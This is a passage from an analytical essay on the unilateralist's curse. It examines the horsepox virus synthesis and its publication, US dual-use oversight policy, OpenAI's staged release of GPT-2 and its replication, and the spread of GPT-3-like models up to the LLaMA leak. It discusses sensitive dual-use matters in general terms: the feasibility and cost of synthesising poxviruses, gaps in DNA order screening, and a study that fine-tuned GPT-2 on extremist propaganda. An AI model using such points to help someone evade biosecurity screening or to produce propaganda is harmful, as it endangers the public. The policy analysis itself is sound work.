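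Two leading journals rejected the paper, and at least one journal mentioned biosecurity concerns. *PLOS One* sent it to a committee on dual-use research, chaired by the poxvirus expert Grant McFadden. Its members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, consulted no outside security experts, and agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and several others wrote to the journal to object. One committee member told NPR that he saw the letters only a few days before publication, but they wouldn't have changed his mind. The paper appeared in January 2018.

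### Did horsepox show the curse?

A month later, Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether the experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos quotes the core of his argument in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (2018). The argument has the same form as the HIV example. Lewis imagines 100 well-meaning scientists who each decide alone whether to synthesise horsepox, when one approval is enough for the work to go ahead. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly approving it, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%.

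A hundred capable groups is probably an overestimate. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, examined the widely repeated claim that the horsepox work took six months and $100,000. They found that this left out years of earlier research and the skills and materials Evans's laboratory already had. They thought only well-resourced groups with experience of poxviruses could repeat it. If there were ten such groups, the same 1% error rate would give a chance of about 10% that at least one would err. The curse would then be much weaker, although the number of capable groups grows as the technology gets cheaper.

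The argument fits publication best, because there are far more journals than poxvirus laboratories. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and, as Inglesby points out, they need only one willing journal. If each journal had a 10% chance of accepting a hazardous paper, and authors were willing to try twenty, they would have an 88% chance of getting it published. Journals that refuse a paper on security grounds therefore achieve little unless other journals know the reasons and give them some weight.

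It is harder to say whether most scientists would have refused, because nobody asked them. The two rejections are weak evidence, since journals turn papers down for many reasons. Scientists also seldom announce that they have decided against a risky project. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the controversy over a 2001 mousepox paper, about researchers who had quietly destroyed their virus stocks after a worrying result. If these stories are true, the published record leaves out many of the people who held back.

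The people who spoke up were divided largely by profession. Many security experts were alarmed, but Evans told STAT that nobody in his field was surprised and that people should "just accept that and move on", as Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* reports. The *PLOS One* committee was unanimous. A vote among poxvirus researchers might well have favoured the work, while one that included security experts might have stopped it, so the principle of conformity gives no clear answer until somebody decides who should vote. The committee's unanimity is also less impressive than it looks, because people with the same training can easily overlook the same risks, and McFadden told NPR that everyone in the poxvirus community "pretty much knows everyone else".

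The project also had commercial motives. In 2014 Evans learned that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample of horsepox, collected from sick horses in Mongolia in 1976. He told NPR that the CDC would have supplied it for research, but that he worried old restrictions might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. His published paper described the sample as unavailable. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said that he learned of the sample only in February 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known earlier. A licensed vaccine could also have earned Tonix a voucher for faster government review of another drug. Companies can resell these vouchers for as much as hundreds of millions of dollars.

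This doesn't mean that Evans or Lederman acted in bad faith, but the basic model leaves such motives out. Earlier consultation was also easier here than in almost any other case. Evans belonged to the relevant WHO committee, and by Lederman's account, a clearer conversation between Evans and his sponsor might have prevented the synthesis.

### Was publishing horsepox a mistake?

Publication might have done more good than harm even if one permissive team and one permissive journal determined the outcome. The case for the project was that horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine. Historical writings suggest that Edward Jenner's original eighteenth-century vaccine may have come from a disease of horses. Evans also expected his methods to help researchers turn poxviruses into treatments for diseases such as cancer.

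Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, rejected this case. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, he argues that the vaccine had a weak scientific foundation and an even weaker business case. In the Pandora Report blog post *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*, he called the research "all risk and no reward". The United States already stockpiled a newer vaccine without the heart problems that had prompted the search for a safer one, and in 2017 it had signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more. Koblentz saw no realistic way for Tonix to bring a competing vaccine to market without government money. Evans told NPR that he could argue both sides "depending on the day of the week".

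Experts also disagreed about how much the paper added to existing knowledge. McFadden considered the technical advance fairly minor, but Endy and Koblentz thought the paper solved problems nobody had solved before. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain difficult even after publication, which limited who could misuse it. If McFadden was right, publishing the full method added little risk but also little scientific benefit, so the case for publication depends heavily on the vaccine.

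Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that publicity about the horsepox paper could also have done harm. Synthetic biologists already knew that somebody could build a large poxvirus, but most other people did not, and news coverage explained it to them. Once the paper was out, its critics could hardly explain the danger without adding to the publicity. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud public argument over whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it and reveals to malicious people which methods experts fear most.

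The alarm did not last. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, which is used in traditional smallpox vaccines. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that almost nobody seemed to notice. Experts may have seen little additional risk once the horsepox method was public, or they may have grown used to something they had recently considered dangerous.

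So far, nobody is known to have used the horsepox paper to make smallpox, and no horsepox vaccine has reached the market. The lack of an attack is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because critics feared a rare disaster. Even if the paper had added a 1% chance of an attack every year, there would be a 91% chance of nine years without one. The lack of a vaccine counts more clearly against the project, because Koblentz had predicted that failure.

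### Reviewing the work earlier

Most of the proposed remedies would move the decision earlier. Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists consider, before starting a project, whether it is likely to produce an information hazard. This includes asking how much the work would add to what is already available, and whether it would supply the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project. They also recommend allowing for later developments, because a harmless finding may become dangerous when a related technique gets cheaper. In their view, uncertainty about the danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard can do far more harm than overestimating it.

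They then advise scientists to work out whom the information would help. A capable government programme may rediscover an easy result by itself, so publishing it gives that programme little and may help defenders, but less skilled people might never find it alone. Finally, they advise looking for a form of disclosure that helps defenders more than attackers, for example by checking who gets access to the details. The bird flu board wanted to do this in 2011 but had no system for it.

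Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says scientists rarely consult others early because a competitor who learned their plans might publish first. He proposes that experts from several fields, with no stake in the result, confidentially review any plan to build a virus that can infect mammals. For less hazardous fields he prefers open preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they begin. He suggests that reviewers of the horsepox project could have found safer ways to get the same benefits, such as testing the vaccine without revealing where the virus came from, or demonstrating the technique on a virus of similar size that had no deadly relative.

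This kind of review gives each scientist access to other people's judgments while stopping is still easy. Its confidentiality also limits the risk that consultation spreads hazardous information. But it works only if everyone capable of the experiment takes part. If review is voluntary, the most optimistic scientists may be the least likely to ask for it.

Esvelt's other proposal would make publication less dangerous. Most people who could assemble a virus cannot make the DNA themselves, so he wants suppliers to check every order against a confidential database of hazardous sequences. In 2018 such checks were voluntary, and suppliers with about 20% of the market did not do them. He estimated that governments could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, when the United States was spending about $7 billion a year on biodefence. Journals and funders could also boycott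 research that used unscreened DNA. In terms of the model, screening reduces the harm that a wrong decision does, however many people can make it. But a single supplier who refuses to screen can undo much of the benefit.

Lentzos would go further and require scientists, funders and publishers to prove there is no danger before they proceed. She argues that weighing risks against benefits doesn't work when both are so uncertain, and that groups should make these decisions openly. The case for collective decisions is strong, but her burden of proof could easily have prolonged the mistake over botulinum toxin H, because nobody could have shown that the sequence was safe to release until other laboratories had tested the toxin.

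### US oversight since horsepox

The United States introduced a dual-use policy in March 2012, just before the bird flu board reversed its recommendation. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Lentzos points out that the policy would not have covered the horsepox research, because the virus was not on the list and a private company had paid for the work. The policy also left most decisions to individual researchers and their institutions. Berger and colleagues think an American university's biosafety committee would probably still have reviewed such a project, though mainly for the risk of accidental infection.

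Later rules closed some of these gaps. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that a policy announced in May 2024 gave research on extinct pathogens the highest level of scrutiny. The policy also asked institutions that received federal life sciences funding to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work.

The current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) is stricter than earlier rules. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A single independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund them.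 Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and a suspension that began in 2025 stays in force until the guidance is out and the review system is running.

Under these rules, an American university could not use federal money to repeat the horsepox experiment if reviewers judged that it could seriously harm society. A private company could still pay for it. A university that receives federal money would have to report the project, and the government strongly encourages such universities to prevent this kind of work, but stopping all private research would require new legislation. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of hazardous papers. It also does not bind a Canadian laboratory with a private sponsor, like the one that did the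 original experiment. Hazardous work can therefore still become public if one combination of country, funder and journal allows it.

The federal system may now have too many vetoes. A project that might fall under the ban needs the support of its own institution, the funding agency and the independent body. If each independently rejected good projects as often as a single actor misjudges them in the basic model, together they would block about 40% of them. The true figure should be lower because the three will probably share information, but the policy gives each of them far more reason to fear approving a bad project than rejecting a good one.

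ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, raised similar concerns in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. According to a Chinese report on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The report quotes Gigi Gronvall, a scientist who co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, as saying that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive,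 depending on how officials apply it.

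## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. It released the model in four steps over the next nine months. Before the last step, two students at Brown University published their own copy. The most permissive actor able to build such a model therefore set the date on which anyone could download one of roughly that power, but the harm OpenAI feared did not visibly follow.

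### What OpenAI withheld and why

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI trained it to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style, often coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed four misuses the laboratory could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model, a technical paper and code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

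OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build the same model and publish it, and hoped only that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. But it didn't know how many capable actors there were, which anyone trying to correct for the curse would want to know. According to OpenAI's own account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory was also unsure before the announcement whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon.

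The day after the decision, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract media attention.

In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its refusal into a staged release of larger and larger versions.

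| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on social impacts, a template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, an updated report |

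OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. In the meantime, it gave four American research institutions access to the larger versions. Under the template agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report on its progress every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues noted that negotiating these agreements took a lot of work, and that every extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

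The developer also chose who could examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should make that choice in future staged releases, so that auditors don't fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

### Connor Leahy holds back

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described training a model the same size as GPT-2 with free computing time from Google. He spent about 200 hours on the project and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. By then he had published his code and a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released.

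On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish the full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He defended the plan in a long essay and asked readers to prove him wrong. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and he talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on GPT-2. The conversation increased his respect for OpenAI's reasoning but didn't convince him.

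A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, changed Leahy's mind. He came to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even those that later proved mistaken. He thought this mattered more than GPT-2 itself. If researchers punished anyone who delayed a release, he reasoned, laboratories would race to publish with fewer and fewer precautions. On 13 June he announced that he would not release his model.

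*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Leahy's second essay, praised him for showing how to avoid the unilateralist's curse. He had considered overturning OpenAI's decision by himself, but first he published his reasons and listened to the replies. He still stood by most of his original arguments. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by "comply in action, defy in thought".

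But he deferred to the laboratory that had raised the concern, not to a majority. Many of the people who wrote to him supported publication, and he thought they might even have been most of them, so he might well have published if he had held a vote among them. Deferring to the laboratory that raised the concern gives a single cautious developer something close to a veto.

Leahy also gave up less by withholding his model than it first appeared. With OpenAI's help, he found that his copy was much worse than the original, and he published the results in *Addendum*. On three standard tests of word prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest official version. But he thought that its faults were easy to fix and that somebody could save computing time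 by starting from its weights, so the risk was not quite zero.

Learning of the failure had at first made Leahy more inclined to publish, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. He called his final decision not to publish "mostly symbolic", a way to show good faith before somebody succeeded. One LessWrong commenter suspected that he had made the choice that looked best after an embarrassing failure. The post's author replied that an argument had changed Leahy's mind, not an hour with friendly people from a prestigious laboratory. His motives were probably mixed, but he consulted others while he could still choose not to publish.

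In another exchange under the post, one commenter thought it would have been more cooperative for Leahy to email OpenAI privately than to issue a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed that if the plan had been private, he would not have had the conversation with Leahy that ended it.

### Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen publish

In August, after OpenAI had released its half-size model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 for anyone to download. Neither student had worked on language models before. They valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, though Google supplied it through the same programme that had helped Leahy. The copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

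They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's delay could help only if the model was hard to copy, and they had just shown that it wasn't. If two beginners could copy it, so could many others. The second was that models like GPT-2 were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders.

The first argument conflates whether others could publish the model with whether they would. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model in the previous six months. Under the principle of conformity, the students had more reason to be careful because so many others could publish.

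The argument is stronger when applied to the people who might misuse the model. A government or a large criminal group could afford $50,000, and restraint at universities would not have stopped either. Solaiman and colleagues accepted this, and expected the staged release mainly to affect people with low or moderate skills and resources. For them, a free download made much more difference than instructions for training a model.

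The students also tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions, without success. OpenAI also had trouble finding out what others were doing. It said that it often didn't know whom to approach at another organisation, and that such conversations meant talking openly about unpublished work. Leahy got to discuss his plan because he announced it in advance. Nobody can say whether a similar discussion would have changed the students' minds, since they disagreed with OpenAI about whether release would help.

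### Grover and the case for arming defenders

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already made the argument about defence. In May 2019 they presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that could both write and detect fake news articles. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, explained the team's reasoning in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019).

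Zellers thought the danger was limited for now. Propaganda has to stay on message, and these models needed a lot of human help to do that. The largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. Defenders also needed a strong generator to study. Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it recognised GPT-2's articles 96% of the time without any training on them. Zellers concluded that withholding such models might make the threat worse.

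The team published the code and the weights of the smaller models, but gave the largest only to research teams that applied and passed a check, more than thirty in all. Zellers said that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this approach. He also complained that his team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", and that the next group might choose different ones. He suggested that reviewers of a paper with a potentially dangerous model could vote on whether to release the weights. Such a vote is one remedy for the curse, although authors could avoid it by posting the files elsewhere.

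Grover's developers also offered a public demo of the full-size model. Jonathan Fly, who spent a night collecting samples from it, wrote in *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* that the demo was "a bit like getting a back door to the full-size GPT-2". It gave only hosted access, and the developers could change it at will. At one point they temporarily replaced the model with a smaller one.

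OpenAI was less convinced that defenders needed the weights. In May it had published about 250,000 sample texts per setting from every size of GPT-2, including the sizes it was withholding, so researchers could train detectors without the generator. Its own best detector used RoBERTa, a Facebook model that analyses text but does not write it. RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar capacity did, contrary to what Grover's developers had found. But samples from the standard model are of limited use against somebody who has retrained it for a particular purpose. Researchers who study that threat need the weights, or at least an agreement like the ones OpenAI signed with its partners.

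### What OpenAI found out before November

The delay gave OpenAI time to collect evidence on how convincing GPT-2's text was, how people might misuse it, and whether anyone could detect it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. In an early study, where researchers chose the more readable outputs, 72% of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles. In a later study, researchers did not select the outputs, and participants rated each story on clarity, accuracy and believability. Stories from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Many participants noticed mistakes but explained them away.

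OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. This was fair, since half-size GPT-2 was already public and the full version added little to it. However, this reasoning can make every step of a staged release look harmless, because each model only has to be slightly more harmful than the one before. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the model OpenAI had released in August.

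Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They generated about fifty passages from each copy and compared the vocabulary and topics with the source material. The passages mostly matched the intended ideology, though one from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam. The study showed that extremists could produce such text, but the researchers did not test whether it would persuade anyone.

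The extra training also made the text harder to detect. Grover's detector missed most of the extremist passages, but it almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated. The Middlebury researchers thought this could still make it useful, since flagging even one or two percent of the texts from a single network would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in a test where half of the texts were machine-written. If GPT-2 wrote only 1% of the posts on a website, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine text would be wrong about five of every six posts it flagged. OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It advised websites to combine detectors with human judgment and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

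OpenAI found very little actual misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2 after the news coverage in February, but the talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not seen them write any code to do so.

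This evidence misses skilled groups, which do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Most of the monitoring also took place while only the smaller versions were public. The monitoring provided reasonable evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse the model, but weak evidence about anyone else.

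### Did GPT-2 show the curse?

The case fits the unilateralist's curse well on the question of who decided. OpenAI and several other capable groups held back, but one pair of students thought that release would do good, and anyone could then download a full-size model more than two months before OpenAI's plan allowed it. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so in its last weeks OpenAI's delay could no longer keep the capability from anyone. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

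The other groups' restraint is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if each had independently judged the full model harmful. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and the Grover team openly followed OpenAI's example, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model the same size as those already public. Some of the groups that OpenAI spoke to may have had commercial reasons to keep their copies private, or no interest in publishing them.

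It is much harder to argue that the students made a mistake. None of the sources that record OpenGPT-2's release link it to a serious disinformation campaign, and OpenAI found no reason in the following months to cancel its own release. Clark (2024) concluded in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later.

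The simple model of the curse helps to explain why someone was likely to publish anyway. If the true value of a release is close to zero, each actor is about as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. With six independent actors, the chance that at least one favours release is then over 98%, although the release makes little net difference. An unwanted release can therefore be a clear example of the most optimistic actor deciding the outcome, even if it does little harm.

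The students' project also had a benefit that depended little on the disputed weights. To train their copy, they built OpenWebText, a public substitute for the training data that OpenAI had kept private. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Facebook had also used it in developing RoBERTa, the model behind OpenAI's detector. The students could have preserved most of that benefit by publishing the dataset and withholding the weights, much as Leahy published his code. Publishing the dataset would still have made it easier for others to copy GPT-2.

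### Clark's second thoughts

Clark helped to write the original announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In his retrospective he defends the forecast of what people would do with language models, but not the forecast of when they would do it or how much it would matter. OpenAI had asked what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself might do, and few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only once chatbots and image generators were easy to use. In his view, the most disruptive use so far was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

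Clark also thinks OpenAI should have tested its fears before acting on them. It had compared synthetic news with real news but had run no experiment on impersonation, for example, and this made its claims harder to trust.

Clark's most interesting criticism is that withholding GPT-2 led people to make more copies of it. People saw OpenAI break with the field's usual openness and wanted to correct that or prove it wrong. Clark suspects that fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had published the model. The basic model of the curse leaves out this effect because it holds the number of capable actors and their opinions fixed. OpenAI's public refusal may have motivated some of the actors who later overrode it, much as a public argument over a dangerous biology paper can draw attention to the method.

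There is mixed evidence that withholding GPT-2 led others to build similar models. Gokaslan and Cohen said they copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it. Clark also lists Grover among the reactions, but its developers wanted to study fake news and partly imitated OpenAI's caution. If OpenAI had published everything in February, there might have been fewer copies, but anyone could have downloaded the full model six months before Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs.

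Clark doubts that restraint could have lasted long. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, after doubling his estimates for both years to be safe. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost at around $20 for a model of the same class. If only the cost of training keeps others from building a model, withholding it can only delay its spread, so the value of withholding it depends on what people do in the meantime.

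The main reply to these criticisms is that the delay was meant as practice for more dangerous models, so the absence of harm from GPT-2 does not count against it. OpenAI said in February 2019 that the field would eventually have to deal with questions of publication, whether or not this decision was right. In November it gave the same reason for finishing the release schedule even though the schedule no longer protected anything. Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy with a similar argument.

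This gives another reason to think the students were wrong to publish. Even if OpenGPT-2 was harmless, laboratories could have concluded from its release that someone would always override a cautious developer, and that caution was therefore pointless. That does not seem to have happened. In 2023, Solaiman found that staged release was still controversial but that some people continued to recommend it. OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

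Practice also has a drawback, since a warning about a model that turns out to be fairly harmless can make people less willing to believe the next one. Clark came to worry about a similar effect in policy, where he thought confident predictions of danger were provoking opposition to the measures they were meant to justify. By 2024 he had become sceptical of licences for AI developers and of rules that would make large open models harder to release. He still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

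## From GPT-3 to the LLaMA leak

In May 2020, about six months after it finished releasing GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters. This time it published no weights, not even for a smaller version. Instead, it offered hosted access, reviewed customers' planned uses, and limited how fast they could generate text. Other developers took about two years to build a comparable model and share the weights with outside researchers. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of stronger and much smaller models that Meta had offered only to approved researchers.

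### How long GPT-3 took to copy

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier searched a database for language models that had used at least a third as much computing as GPT-3, and asked researchers about others. He then chose nine models to study in detail, including GPT-3. Two were clearly weaker, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts to build something similar. He also consulted about thirty experts.

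DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but it said nothing publicly for another year and never released the weights. The first developer to copy GPT-3 on purpose and succeed was Meta, which published OPT-175B after 23 months. Cottier estimated what each project took:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
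| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough; the $49 million, for example, could be anything from $15 million to $130 million. Copying became cheaper mainly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

Even at the lower price, Meta spent about 120 times the computing cost of the Brown University students' copy of GPT-2, which appeared six months after OpenAI announced the original. Withholding weights therefore delayed others for much longer when few organisations could afford to train a replacement.

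If anything, 23 months understates the delay. OPT-175B scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Cottier later accepted that it was probably much weaker in general use. He was 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

### What OpenAI gave away without the weights

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper described the model's design and its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's team largely followed them. Cottier estimated that publishing these settings saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, or several hundred thousand dollars in Meta's case. EleutherAI, a research collective, also used GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own.

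OpenAI did not publish its training code. Cottier guessed that the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI, a small group, by about two months and Meta, a large company, by about two weeks.

The most useful information may have been that the approach worked. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) estimates that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build something similar, but they had not fully appreciated how much a language model would improve with size. Cottier's best guess is that learning about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, though he thought it could have been anywhere from one to 18.

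Much of the excitement came after the paper, when people with hosted access began posting examples on Twitter of what GPT-3 could do. Hosted access protected the weights, but it also let potential competitors see the model's capabilities. Some researchers who worried about AI risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had held the paper back for about four months.

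Cottier calls the wider process a "diffusion cascade", in which developers publish software, data and smaller models that each make it easier to reproduce a model that remains closed. For example, Nvidia's public training software, Megatron-LM, helped Meta, EleutherAI and others build their models. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on data that EleutherAI had collected and published.

A paper or piece of software may therefore do almost no harm by itself but still raise N, the number of actors capable of making a later, more dangerous decision. A researcher who considers only the immediate effects of publishing will miss this risk.

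In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues apply the curse to this problem. They argue that even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy it, so sharing research with everyone helps the least careful groups most. The GPT-3 case supports only part of this argument. OpenAI's paper did help others to catch up, but DeepMind was the first to do so, and it did not make its model's weights widely available. Nor did any other developer that built a comparable model before Meta. The high cost of training temporarily kept most other groups from building one.

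### The case for downloadable weights

OpenAI, DeepMind and Google all cited the risk of misuse as one reason for withholding models. They also had products and research advantages to protect. Commercial interests could favour openness too. Nvidia published its Megatron-LM software, which encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips, but not the weights of its own Megatron model.

Several groups thought closed models were a greater problem than open ones. One was EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded the group to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that fell well short of GPT-3 but that anyone could download. EleutherAI said open access was critical for research, particularly on AI safety and on how models' abilities change with size. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company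 that wanted to test its hardware, supplied the computing for free.

Meta gave similar reasons for OPT-175B three months later. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that only a few rich laboratories could study such models fully, and that this held back work on bias and toxic language. Zhang and colleagues also hoped to spare others the energy needed to train another model of this size. But they considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and in their tests OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. Meta therefore let anyone download the smaller versions but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use.

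BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, went further in July 2022 by releasing BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download without asking permission. French research agencies had provided €3 million for computing. BigScience said it wanted to make it easier for universities, nonprofits and small companies to study large language models.

These groups disagreed with OpenAI about whether release would do good, which is the kind of disagreement the curse describes. They were also partly reacting to OpenAI's secrecy, and Clark suspected the same had happened with GPT-2.

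Once weights were available, far more people could use a GPT-3-like model without supervision. According to Cottier's *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, every publicly known developer of such a model by mid-2022 was either a company with more than $10 million or a partner of one. He estimated that about 5,000 people had the skills to run BLOOM on their own, though the number could have been anywhere from 100 to 45,000. Renting the hardware cost about $240 a day.

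### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, saying it would help researchers who lacked large computing facilities (Meta AI, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor.

LLaMA benefited from what other laboratories had published about closed models. DeepMind never released the weights of its Chinchilla model, but the Chinchilla paper showed that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing by training smaller models on more text. Touvron and colleagues took this idea further, training even their smallest model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also borrowed design features from the papers on GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, whose weights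 were not public either.

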